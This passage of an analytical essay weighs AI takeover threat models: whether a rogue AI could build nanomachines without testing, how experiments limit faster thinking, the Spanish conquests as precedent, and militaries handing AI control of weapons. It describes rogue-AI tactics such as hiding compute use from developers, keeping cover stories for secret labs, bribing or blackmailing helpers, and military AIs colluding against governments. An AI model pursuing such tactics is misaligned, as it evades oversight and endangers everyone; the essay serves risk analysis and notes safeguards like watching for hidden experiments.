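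Blue and colleagues also wanted a tool that would reliably remove silicon atoms. They replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon with another carbon atom, which makes the bond about 6 kcal/mol stronger, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 tries. With such a wide margin, they could identify the right design from an imperfect calculation, which is consistent with Drexler's argument about safety margins. Both papers come from a company that hopes to sell the technology, and the second paper's data are not public.

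AI could also speed up the experiments themselves. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have built an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. But 18 atoms on a cold silicon surface are a very early step towards a working nanofactory, which would also need raw material, energy and a way to move around.

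### Could it work on the first try?

Within about a week of Yudkowsky's list, Nikita Sokolsky's *Contra EY* (2022) asked whether an AI could destroy humanity without trial and error. The 2023 nanobots post argues that it could not do so with nanomachines, because intelligence cannot extract information that existing data do not contain. An AI would have to make the new parts, measure how they behaved, and get detailed reports from a good laboratory on how each prototype failed. It could not easily disguise these experiments as unrelated research, because unrelated research would not produce the measurements it needed.

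Testing parts separately is valuable even when each one is likely to work. Suppose a machine has 50 new parts, each with a 95% chance of working as calculated. The chance that all of them work is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A designer who can test the parts separately will typically find two or three that fail and can fix them.

Defenders of the scenario reply that an AI could include backups. With two independent designs for every part, the chance that both designs for a given part fail is 0.25%, and the whole machine works about 88% of the time. This large improvement depends on the designs failing for unrelated reasons. If the AI calculated them all with the same flawed approximation, one error could spoil both versions of many parts. Choosing designs that depend on different physics would help, as would building machines that test and adjust themselves.

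A mind that made fewer mistakes could also learn more from each experiment and from the huge number of measurements chemists have already published. This is a good reason to expect it to need fewer rounds of testing than people would, but not to rule out testing altogether, because even a careful calculation can be inaccurate if the approximation it uses is poor.

In *Tinker*, a 2024 Asimov Press short story by Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, an AI discovers a better approximation for density functional theory (DFT) and uses it to design bacteria that build computer chips. The AI simulates each step hundreds of times, but its first prototype is still full of faults, and it needs hundreds of attempts in a real laboratory to get useful chips. A short story can't prove anything about chemistry, but Ngo studied large-scale risks from AI, and even his far-superhuman designer needs human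 technicians and months of work.

Running the simulations might expose a rogue AI. titotal points out that if a model secretly spent half its computing power simulating proteins, its developers would probably replace it with a more efficient one or investigate why it was so slow. A reader of the nanobots post saw a vicious circle, in which the AI needs enormous computing power to design nanomachines but needs nanomachines to build its own computers. The AI could break the circle by stealing or renting computers, though it would risk being discovered.

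titotal puts the chance that at least one stage of Yudkowsky's plan is impossible to get right with almost no experiments at more than 99%. This is a personal guess, and titotal warns that some stages fall outside computational physics. The evidence from chemistry supports a more modest conclusion. Simulation can already eliminate many bad designs and sometimes find a good one, but it has not yet produced anything close to a new kind of self-copying machine, with or without testing.

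### The version with no warning

The argument that a rogue AI would be dangerous depends much less on nanotechnology than the technology's fame suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it "isn't critical" to their argument, and the takeover story in their book does not assume that the AI can build whatever it likes atom by atom. The population of human-level AIs that Karnofsky describes would not need nanotechnology either, nor would an AI that took over existing weapons and institutions.

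Nanotechnology matters most to the scenario in which everyone dies without warning. An AI might find easier ways to kill people, but its computers would still depend on people for power, chips and repairs. Self-copying molecular factories could supply all three quickly and in secret. Without them or something equally powerful, the AI would have to keep people working for it or build up robots and industry first, and either would give people more time to notice.

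If the design needs even a few dozen rounds of testing, this version is also much harder to keep secret. The AI would have to rent or build a laboratory, hire staff, order equipment and keep up a cover story while its prototypes failed. titotal suggests that watching for such experiments could be an important safeguard, especially with help from other AIs.

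## Laboratory science: how far experiments limit a faster thinker

Cells grow at the same pace no matter how fast a biologist thinks. In mathematics and code-breaking, a computer can check many ideas within moments, and in chemistry a simulation can sometimes replace a test. But much of laboratory science depends on slow physical experiments, so even a very fast thinker has to wait for results.

### What the waiting costs

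Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra workers can speed up a job, also limits the gain from faster thought. Suppose thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, while testing takes as long as before. The whole project then goes

*S* = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Take a ten-year project with nine years of thinking and one year of testing, so that *p* is 0.9. At 10,000 times human speed, the figure that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the nine years of thinking take about eight hours. The testing still takes a year, so the project goes only about ten times as fast.

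If thinking becomes 10,000 times faster but testing does not speed up, a project that is half thinking goes about twice as fast, and one that is 99% thinking goes about 99 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast thinking, the second project would go only 100 times as fast, and the first would still go only twice as fast. For a project to go 5,000 times as fast, testing could take up no more than about one ten-thousandth of the original time, which is less than nine hours in a ten-year project.

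### More ideas than scientists can test

Scientists already report something like this. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 of them on behalf of Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, that means doing the same work about 1.2 times as fast. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk.

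Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Codreanu told Hall that this burden varies by field. Formal rules are enough to check a proof, but checking what a predicted protein does requires making it and testing it in a living system.

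These are scientists' own estimates, and the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The extra ideas in a growing backlog can also still be useful. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year does better with a hundred to choose from than with twelve, if it can tell which are promising.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions and estimated how much further AI could speed up science. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), researchers in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40% of their time on physical work. Anthropic's economic model predicts that if AI did everything else, these fields would produce three to four times as much scientific output from the same budget. In computing, mathematics and statistics, it predicts 15 to 16 times as much. With current AI, it predicts 1.41 times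 as much in chemistry and about twice as much in computing and statistics. Nobody has yet measured gains of this size.

Amdahl's law gives a lower ceiling than Anthropic's model. If 40% of the work stays as slow as before, a project can go at most 2.5 times as fast. The two figures can differ because Anthropic estimated output per dollar, while Amdahl's law is about time. A laboratory that saves money on thinking can hire more people to run experiments and take on more projects at once, but each project may still take as long as before. For a rogue AI trying to finish one project before anyone noticed, time would matter more than output per dollar.

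Working hours are also an imperfect guide to how long a project takes. A biologist may spend an hour setting up a cell culture and then wait a week for it to grow. Only the hour counts as physical work, since the biologist can do something else during the week. Thinking faster would not by itself shorten the wait, so testing could easily take more than 40% of a biology project's calendar time.

### Changing the experiments

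Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* (If Anyone Builds It) that a faster mind would approach experiments differently from people. It might find the answer in existing data or think of a quicker test. It could run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel instead of a single slow, reliable one, or combine several questions in one complicated experiment and separate the results afterwards. It could also build faster instruments, or design a device that works whichever of its guesses is right.

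If such methods make testing *t* times faster, the formula becomes

*S* = 1/((1 − *p*)/*t* + *p*/*s*).

The table shows how many times faster the whole project goes when *s* is 10,000.

| Share of project spent thinking | Testing unchanged | Testing 5 times faster | Testing 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 90% | 10 | 50 | 480 |
| 99% | 99 | 480 | 3,300 |

Once thinking is this fast, nearly all further gains come from testing. The argument for very fast research therefore depends on how large *t* could be, and some ways of raising it are better supported by evidence than others.

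The best-documented saving is in the number of experiments. A self-driving lab uses machine learning to choose experiments and automated equipment to carry them out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how much such labs gain by choosing well. Its "acceleration factor" is the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach a goal, divided by the number the algorithm needs. The median across published studies was 6, and the factor tended to be higher when there were more ingredients or settings to adjust.

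When each strategy had run the same number of experiments, the algorithm's advantage in results peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting, or 50 to 100 experiments for five settings. After that, a simpler strategy starts to catch up. A sixfold saving in experiments is realistic for some problems, but the reference strategy may be as crude as choosing at random, and an experienced chemist would do better than that. These labs also search for the best recipe within a range that people have already chosen. Working out what to look for may need more experiments, or different ones.

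Combining samples can reduce the number of tests even further in the right circumstances. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 samples contains a certain substance. Testing them separately takes up to 1,000 tests, but a chemist could find the sample with ten. The chemist gives each sample a different ten-digit binary number, then mixes a little of every sample whose first digit is 1 into the first pool, a little of every sample whose second digit is 1 into the second pool, and so on. The ten pools can be tested at the same time, and the results give the sample's number, with 1 for each positive test and 0 for each negative one. The method fails if several samples contain the substance or if mixing dilutes it too much to detect, and each test still takes as long as before.

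Tests of large effects need less data too. In a typical drug trial, the number of patients required falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Amodei observes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. An AI that designed better drugs would need smaller trials, but it would still take a year to see whether a patient stayed well for a year.

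Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of faster instruments. It finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Better equipment and methods removed a bottleneck, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years. The project still took 13 years because they had to develop the equipment and methods first. A fast thinker would design them sooner but would also have to get them built and working.

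The idea that a faster thinker could skip experiments altogether has the least evidence behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of general relativity, which they say waited eight years for a test on new data, during the solar eclipse of 1919. They argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait, because the theory already explained the drift in Mercury's orbit. The eight years count from 1911, when Einstein made an early prediction of how much the sun bends starlight. That prediction was half as large as the one he made with the finished theory in 1915. He corrected it without any new measurement of starlight, which supports their view of what thought can do. But anyone who had trusted the first prediction enough to skip the test would have been wrong by a factor of two.

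### Laboratories that run themselves

Robots could save time between experiments. In October 2026, Zhang Mengran, a reporter for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, described an AI-run laboratory at Google where a robot handles the liquids. The AI designs a molecule, plans an experiment and uses the result to change its next design. Software called VERID keeps an up-to-date digital model of the workbench, including the position of the robot's arm, the amount of liquid in each container and the supply of pipette tips. Before sending the robot a command, the software checks it for errors, such as a collision or a pipette that would draw up air.

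In one experiment involving myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle, an AI found what seemed to be a better molecule, but control samples included for comparison showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The AI changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Without the controls, it would have based further designs on a false success, and more thinking would have compounded the error.

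Google's laboratory is still a prototype, and people review the molecular sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot. It mainly saves the tedious work between a prediction and its test. Губайловский reports in *«ИИ-исследователь» самостоятельно выдвигает гипотезы и ставит биологические эксперименты с помощью роботов* that researchers in Sweden have combined language models, databases and laboratory robots into a system that forms biological hypotheses and tests them. The American company Ginkgo Bioworks also runs an autonomous laboratory. Its co-founder Reshma Shetty told Riddle (2026), in *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, how strange it was to first see a lab notebook entry written by the model.

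Some automated labs work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests the kind of human help they still need. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that robots can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The labs can also be prohibitively expensive.

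A week has 168 hours, so equipment that people used for only 40 of them could do about four times as much work. If a project also needed only a sixth as many experiments, its testing would go about 25 times as fast. If 90% of the project had been thinking, the whole project would then go roughly 250 times as fast, and ten years of work would take about two weeks. This is a generous estimate for a project that suits automation perfectly. Cells already grow overnight, so running a laboratory around the clock saves much less time when growth is the slow part.

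### How firm the limits are

Amodei, who heads Anthropic and used to work in biology, argued in 2024 that very powerful AI would change the world substantially, but not within days. He suggests asking what else intelligence needs to be useful, just as an air force needs planes as well as pilots. The outside world may respond slowly, or the necessary data may not exist. Some systems are so chaotic that even a superb forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead than is possible now. Laws and human habits slow many projects, and the laws of physics set limits that cannot be changed.

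Amodei thinks intelligence could gradually get around most of these limits, for example by finding a test on cells that replaces one on live animals. He estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, often a new tool, and that these discoveries account for more than half of its progress. A few people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

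On this basis, Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The two rates are similar, so his doubt is about the minimum time a chain of experiments takes. Many independent projects can run at the same time, but five years allow five times as many consecutive experiments as one year.

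MIRI's figure of two hundred years of progress a week is about a thousand times faster than Amodei's main estimate. Amodei assumes slower AIs, at 10 to 100 times human speed, but that explains little of the difference. If 90% of a project is thinking, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of about 9 when thinking is 100 times faster and about 10 when it is 10,000 times faster. The rest of the gap comes from different expectations about how much testing time an AI could save and how much it could gain from working in parallel.

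Amodei's estimate has been criticized as both too fast and too slow. Tyler Cowen, in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), expects slower progress because he considers human imperfections, institutions and laws bigger obstacles than Amodei does. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* wondered how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks.

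Cowen's objection is weaker against a rogue AI, which would not ask a regulator for permission. Amodei's estimate explicitly assumes an AI that does not want to break laws or harm people. But a rogue AI would lose advantages that his "country of geniuses" has, such as the open cooperation of hospitals, universities and suppliers. It could ignore safety rules in its own laboratory, though an accident there might reveal the project.

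In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the limits lie further outside the AI. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better training data. AlphaZero needed only a few hours, but the cars needed more than two decades. Driving mistakes, unlike chess mistakes, can kill people, so developers could expand each round of driving only a little beyond the one before.

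They expect similar delays wherever errors are costly and simulation is difficult. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, so an AI would have to learn it through experience in each one. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, and societies will not and should not let AI developers scale these up quickly.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, responds that teenagers need only a few months of occasional lessons to learn to drive, and that some can manage tolerably with no more than twenty hours at the wheel. The group suggests that self-driving cars took longer because they needed far more data to learn the same thing, and that future AIs may need less. It sees no reason why AIs' data efficiency should stop improving at the human level. It adds that ChatGPT has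 hundreds of millions of conversations a day, from which a more efficient learner might gain a good deal of social knowledge.

This reply shows that learning to drive need not take twenty years. But a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move, and examiners accept a risk of accidents from new drivers that they might not accept from a company's entire fleet. More importantly, efficient learning reduces how many observations a learner needs, but each observation still takes just as long. If a treatment's side effects take two years to appear, even a learner that needed only one trial would have to wait two years.

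*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates Narayanan and Kapoor's wider thesis that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, which gives people many chances to shape the outcome, even if AI learns to improve itself. A rogue AI fits this thesis poorly because it would act without anyone deciding to deploy it. It would not have to persuade hospitals to adopt its inventions or wait for factories to reorganise. It would mostly avoid the delays of human adoption, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and equipment to be built.

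### Estimating one technology at a time

Much of this dispute is about "progress" in general, but technologies differ widely in how much testing they need. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho argue that researchers have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but much less about how difficult particular inventions are. They propose choosing one technology, defining it precisely, and specifying the AIs' abilities, number, speed and equipment. Researchers would then estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

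Denain and Ho know of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build. Binder found that the system could double in size within weeks. At four weeks per doubling, it would grow about a thousandfold in 40 weeks. The estimate is useful because its main assumption, abundant robot labour, is easy to see. A rogue AI without robots would need additional time to obtain or build them first.

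Denain and Ho argue that some people have predicted technology decades ahead. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first reached space. They admit that they chose successful examples. Drexler's 1992 designs for molecular factories used much the same approach, and after more than thirty years nobody has built one. Such calculations are better at showing that a technology is possible than at showing how many experiments it will take to develop.

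It is also hard to model a mind much smarter than one's own. Denain and Ho suggest first estimating what a billion AIs could do if each matched the best human experts. If these AIs could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. Smarter AIs might also succeed where the expert-level ones would fail, and the estimate would then show which additional ability they needed.

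Suppose researchers want a yeast that produces a medicine, and need 20 rounds of work, each with four weeks of thinking and two weeks of growing and measuring yeast. The project would take them 120 weeks. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster but ran the same experiments would still need about 40 weeks. If it chose its experiments well enough to need only five rounds, it would finish in ten weeks, and robots that halved the testing time would reduce that to five. Making the AI think another ten times faster would save only minutes, but each extra round would add at least a week.

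## The Spanish conquests: what history shows about capability gaps

A rogue AI that had finished its research and had better technology and plans than its opponents would still control very little of the world's money, land or machinery. The third of the four steps, decisive advantage, assumes it could win anyway. Defenders of this step often point to the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred soldiers brought down empires of several million people.

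### How the argument uses the conquistadors

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that the conquistadors came to dominate others through relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning. They add that the two sides had much the same brains, and expect an AI's advantages to be far larger. They make the longer argument in chapter 6 of their book, "We'd Lose". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think even an AI about as clever as a moderate human genius would outcompete humanity through speed and numbers.

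*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes the comparison in much more detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, was arguing against the simple view that an AI starting out in one laboratory would need godlike intelligence or technology to conquer the world, because it would have to become stronger than everyone else combined. He described this view in a talk that June (*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*).

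Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors won with a tiny share of the world's resources, little information about their enemies, and only somewhat better technology and cunning, even while fighting each other. He concludes that a small AI taking over the world in mildly favourable circumstances is more plausible than people tend to think. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, limited this conclusion to times of chaos and disruption after readers told him he had neglected disease. He dropped the caveat after reading three long history books.

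### Mexico and Peru

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers at the start | About 500 | 168 |
| Horses at the start | 13 to 16 | 62 |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors in the final siege | Inca generals, and peoples whom the Incas had conquered |
| Epidemic | Smallpox, from 1520 | Probably smallpox, before the Spaniards arrived |
| Political division | Rivals and subject cities that resented Aztec rule | A civil war between two brothers |
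| Time to take the capital | 28 months after landing | A year after capturing the emperor |

Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with steel swords, a few cannon and, by the count of one of his soldiers, 13 men with handguns. He fought some local peoples and allied with others on his way to Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, an island city of over 200,000 people. There he took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage and tried to rule through him. The expedition was illegal, and the governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest Cortés. Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army, but he still could not hold the city. Its people rose against the Spaniards, who fled by night in the summer of 1520 and lost several hundred men.

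Tlaxcala, an independent state and an old enemy of the Aztecs, took the Spaniards in. Smallpox then swept through the region and killed Moctezuma's successor after about 80 days in power. When the siege that decided the war began in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and, on Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. The two sides were probably of roughly similar size, and about 99% of the attackers were local people. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk wrote that the conquistadors defeated empires ten thousand times bigger than themselves, but that comparison excludes their allies.

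The Spaniards' knowledge of shipbuilding mattered a great deal in this siege, because Tenochtitlan stood in a lake and the Aztecs had hundreds of canoes. Over the winter, Spanish carpenters built 13 armed sailing boats with ironwork and rigging that Cortés had saved from his own ships. Thousands of Tlaxcalans carried the parts overland to the lake, and the boats helped cut off the city's food and water. In terms of the four steps, the Spaniards converted knowledge into technology in only months, but they needed imported metal and a great deal of local labour to do it.

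Francisco Pizarro's first success depended on one ambush. The Inca emperor Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war, and he let Pizarro approach because Pizarro promised peace. In November 1532 the Spaniards attacked the emperor's retinue, most of them unarmed, and captured Atahualpa. Men with swords and lances did most of the killing. Kokotajlo credits a volley of gunfire, but Pizarro had only about a dozen handguns. Atahualpa's army of tens of thousands was camped nearby but did not attack while Pizarro held him. The Spaniards gave orders through Atahualpa for months, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, with Inca help.

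Keeping Peru was harder. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled in 1536 and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, largely by ambushing them in narrow mountain valleys where horses were little use. He failed to retake Cuzco, but the Spaniards did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

### What the Spaniards knew and where they were lucky

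To separate the effect of weapons from the effect of skill, Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. He doubts the warriors would have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country much better than the Spaniards did. His "non-expert guess" is that the Spaniards were better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. They had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés that capturing an emperor could be more valuable than winning a battle.

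Much of the evidence for this cunning comes from the Spaniards themselves. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that their letters and memoirs present an exploitative project as a just war. Cortés had another reason to exaggerate his own part, because he was writing to a king whose governor he had disobeyed. Cañizares-Esguerra writes in *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, a review of a 2018 book by the historian Matthew Restall, that every account since 1520 has assumed Cortés led the conquest, and that Restall's book undermines this assumption. If the Tlaxcalans and their neighbours were largely fighting their own war, with the Spaniards as useful auxiliaries, the conquest is weaker evidence that a few clever outsiders can steer a large society.

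How much Cortés's luck mattered depends partly on how much the conquest relied on his local allies. Weapons and Warfare's *Tenochtitlán, June 30, 1521* describes a day in the siege when he escaped only because one of his men died saving him, and suggests that the conquest would have collapsed if the Aztecs had captured him. But an army that was 99% local might have carried on without him. An AI with copies in several places would be much harder to remove than a single commander.

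Europeans had learned to make steel, guns and ships and to ride horses, so these are fair examples of a lead in knowledge. Resistance to smallpox was luck, because nobody on either side knew what caused the disease, and so was the civil war in Peru. Cortés was also lucky to find two interpreters: a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned a Maya language, and Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both that language and the Aztecs' own. Without them, he would have struggled to find out who resented whom.

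An AI might not need the luck the Spaniards had. Today's models can already use all the major languages, no AI can catch a human disease, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's story the AI starts the pandemic itself. An AI could plan for advantages that the Spaniards got by chance, but its plan could fail.

Kokotajlo's third case is his best answer to the objection that disease explains the conquests. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque helped plan the capture of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean in 1506, and over the next several years he took many of them, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. As Kokotajlo notes, neither plague nor civil war helped him, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo overstates Afonso's success when he writes that the plan was complete by 1513. Afonso failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, that year, and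 rival merchants kept trading through it. Holding ports is also much less than ruling an empire. Still, a thousand men with somewhat better ships gained a remarkable amount, partly because the ships let them choose where to fight and leave when they were losing.

### Wars that the better-armed side lost

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the winners because, he says, the conquistadors had few failures. When asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that perhaps a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force that tried to arrest Cortés, led one of these parties. He marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived.

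In Chile, the Spaniards met organised resistance they could not overcome. They had the same kinds of weapons that had worked in Peru, but the Mapuche had no emperor to capture and soon learned to fight on horseback. In December 1598 about 300 Mapuche surprised the Spanish governor's camp at Curalaba and killed him and nearly all of his 50 or so soldiers. Within a few years the Mapuche had driven the Spaniards out of seven towns, and they stayed independent until the 1880s. In Mexico and Peru, the Spaniards had taken over a working system of tribute and obedience from the top. The modern world has nearly 200 governments and no emperor, so in this respect it is more like Chile.

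The United States had a far larger technological lead in Vietnam. It had about 543,000 troops there at the peak, and its aircraft dropped more than seven million tons of bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, over three times what they dropped in the Second World War. About 58,000 Americans died, the last combat troops left in 1973, and North Vietnam won the war two years later. Soviet missiles and Chinese supplies had narrowed the gap, much as other AIs might help people against a rogue one. But the Americans left largely because the public had tired of a distant war that did not threaten their own country. An AI fighting for its existence would not depend on public support and could not withdraw to a safe home country. Vietnam therefore shows that the side with better technology can lose, but it is weaker evidence that an AI would lose for the same reason.

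### Lee's objection: intelligence was not what decided these wars

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this part of the argument is the weakest. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he points out that Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb and Alan Turing helped break Nazi codes, yet none of them gained much political power. Less brilliant politicians stayed in charge because they controlled the people and equipment that made the ideas useful. Lee argues that a rogue AI would start with a "massive material disadvantage" against governments and large companies.

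Lee had made a similar argument two years earlier, in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. When Szilard realised in 1939 that a fission bomb was possible, he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt rather than building one himself. The project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. Lee also imagines sending a modern weapons expert back 100,000 years. The expert would starve, or the Neanderthals would kill him, long before he could make a gun.

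A participant in the discussion at Understanding AI applies this to the Americas, arguing that Europeans were no smarter than the people they conquered and that, without the weapons they had brought, they would have needed decades to make guns or other metal tools. This is a good objection to treating the conquests as a contest of intelligence. The conquests show what a capability gap can do once it exists, but not that a smarter mind could create one quickly. To support that claim, Yudkowsky and Soares would need the evidence about research speed.

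The wartime scientists are a less convincing example. They wanted the Allies to win, and none of them tried to overthrow Roosevelt or Churchill, so it is hard to know what they could have done with different aims. Cortés, by contrast, turned against his superiors and succeeded. An AI would not be in the position of Lee's time traveller, because it would start in a world full of factories and laboratories. Like Cortés's carpenters, it would have parts and people to carry them, but it would first have to get the use of them through payment, trickery or force.

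Lee also argues in his review that people would have their own AI advisers. The gap that matters would then be between the best AI and "humans advised by the second-best AI", which could be fairly small if rival companies are only months behind. But advice would help only if people could act on it in time. The Aztecs had no comparable advisers, while some of Afonso's opponents had access to such help and still lost. Kokotajlo notes that the Ottomans, for example, could hire European mercenaries.

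### Allies, and a lead that grows

Supporters of the comparison accept that the conquistadors depended on local people. Kokotajlo calls military takeover a "diplomatic process", in which each victory brings in allies for the next fight. People also tend to obey whichever ruler they expect others to obey, so a side gains support just by seeming likely to win. Someone in the discussion compared this to an epidemic, where a small change in how easily an infection spreads decides whether it dies out or reaches everyone. If an army doubles with each victory, 500 soldiers become 128,000 after eight victories. If it instead loses a fifth of its soldiers in each victory and gains no allies, only 84 are left. A small advantage could therefore have a very large effect if it was enough to keep the army growing.

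For AI, Kokotajlo imagines a war between people who have AI advisers and people who do not, after which the advisers turn out to be the real rulers. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, as summarised by AI Frontiers, describes more direct methods, in which an AI pays people to act for it or blackmails them with stolen secrets. Their example is Truth_Terminal, a language model with an account on X that asked for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. But a human developer ran that account, and giving money to an odd chatbot in public is very different from helping it against one's own government.

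The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés because they wanted to defeat the Aztecs, not out of affection, and they had no need to keep the alliance secret. Lee doubts that an AI could find such help. He argues in his 2023 article that it would need co-conspirators who kept a secret from friends and family for months or years, and that it would struggle to inspire such loyalty because it has no friends and could never meet anyone in person. But an AI that offered one government a victory over another would be relying on rivalry, which is much easier to find than that kind of loyalty.

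It is unclear whether such allies would trust the AI. *Cortes, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* argues that the Spaniards gave their allies substantial long-term benefits, and that an AI might also find it worthwhile to keep its promises. Tlaxcala, for example, kept special privileges under Spanish rule. But the Spaniards also broke treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region, and a government that knew this history could be wary of a rogue AI's offer.

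An AI's lead could also grow during the conflict. The Spaniards' enemies adapted as the wars went on; the Aztecs fixed captured swords to long poles to use against horses, and Manco Inca learned to ride. An AI could keep doing research while it fought. Forethought estimated that the AI industry makes its software ten times as efficient every year. If a rogue AI matched that rate for 28 months, the length of Cortés's war, it could run more than 200 times as many copies of itself on the same chips. Its opponents' AIs would be improving too, and the rogue AI would have to protect its chips and electricity throughout. Testing and building new weapons might still take much of those 28 months.

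The conquests show that a technological lead can be decisive for a side that starts with far fewer people. The lead usually worked through hostages, sieges and tens of thousands of local people who fought, carried supplies and collected tribute. To win in the same way, a rogue AI would need people willing to do such work, or machines that could do it instead.

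## Armed forces: whether an AI would need robots and weapons after all

Most of the people who fought for Cortés were local warriors with their own reasons to fight, which robots would not need. Some safety researchers expect a rogue AI to win with military machines that people build and then hand over to it. If they are right, the threat does include robot armies, although the AI would acquire its army before any fighting began.

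### Weapons that people hand over

In an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, Omar Khursheed makes the claim in the title. A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. Jake Steckler disputes the claim in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), but treats Khursheed's post as a summary of the field. According to Steckler, in the most common version of the scenario, armed forces build AI-enabled drones and other weapons, give AI more and more control over them, and then lose them to it. The AI needs no secret factory in this version because it uses weapons that taxpayers have already paid for.

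In Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used for his AI population, explains why armed forces might take such a risk. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already rely on it to find and fix flaws fast enough. Eventually every country's military would depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI. These AIs would probably have been trained in similar ways, which could give them similar incentives to undermine human control. Cotra thinks the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries might then cooperate against both governments, even if their own goals differed.

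Cotra also describes how a research lead could become military power. The top AI companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would amount to two and a half years of progress at the normal pace, and there might be no other AI good enough to defend against the leader's. The government would then have to rely on the leading company's AI for protection. If that AI were secretly loyal to the company, she writes, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the government. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to invent weapons that threatened the US military.

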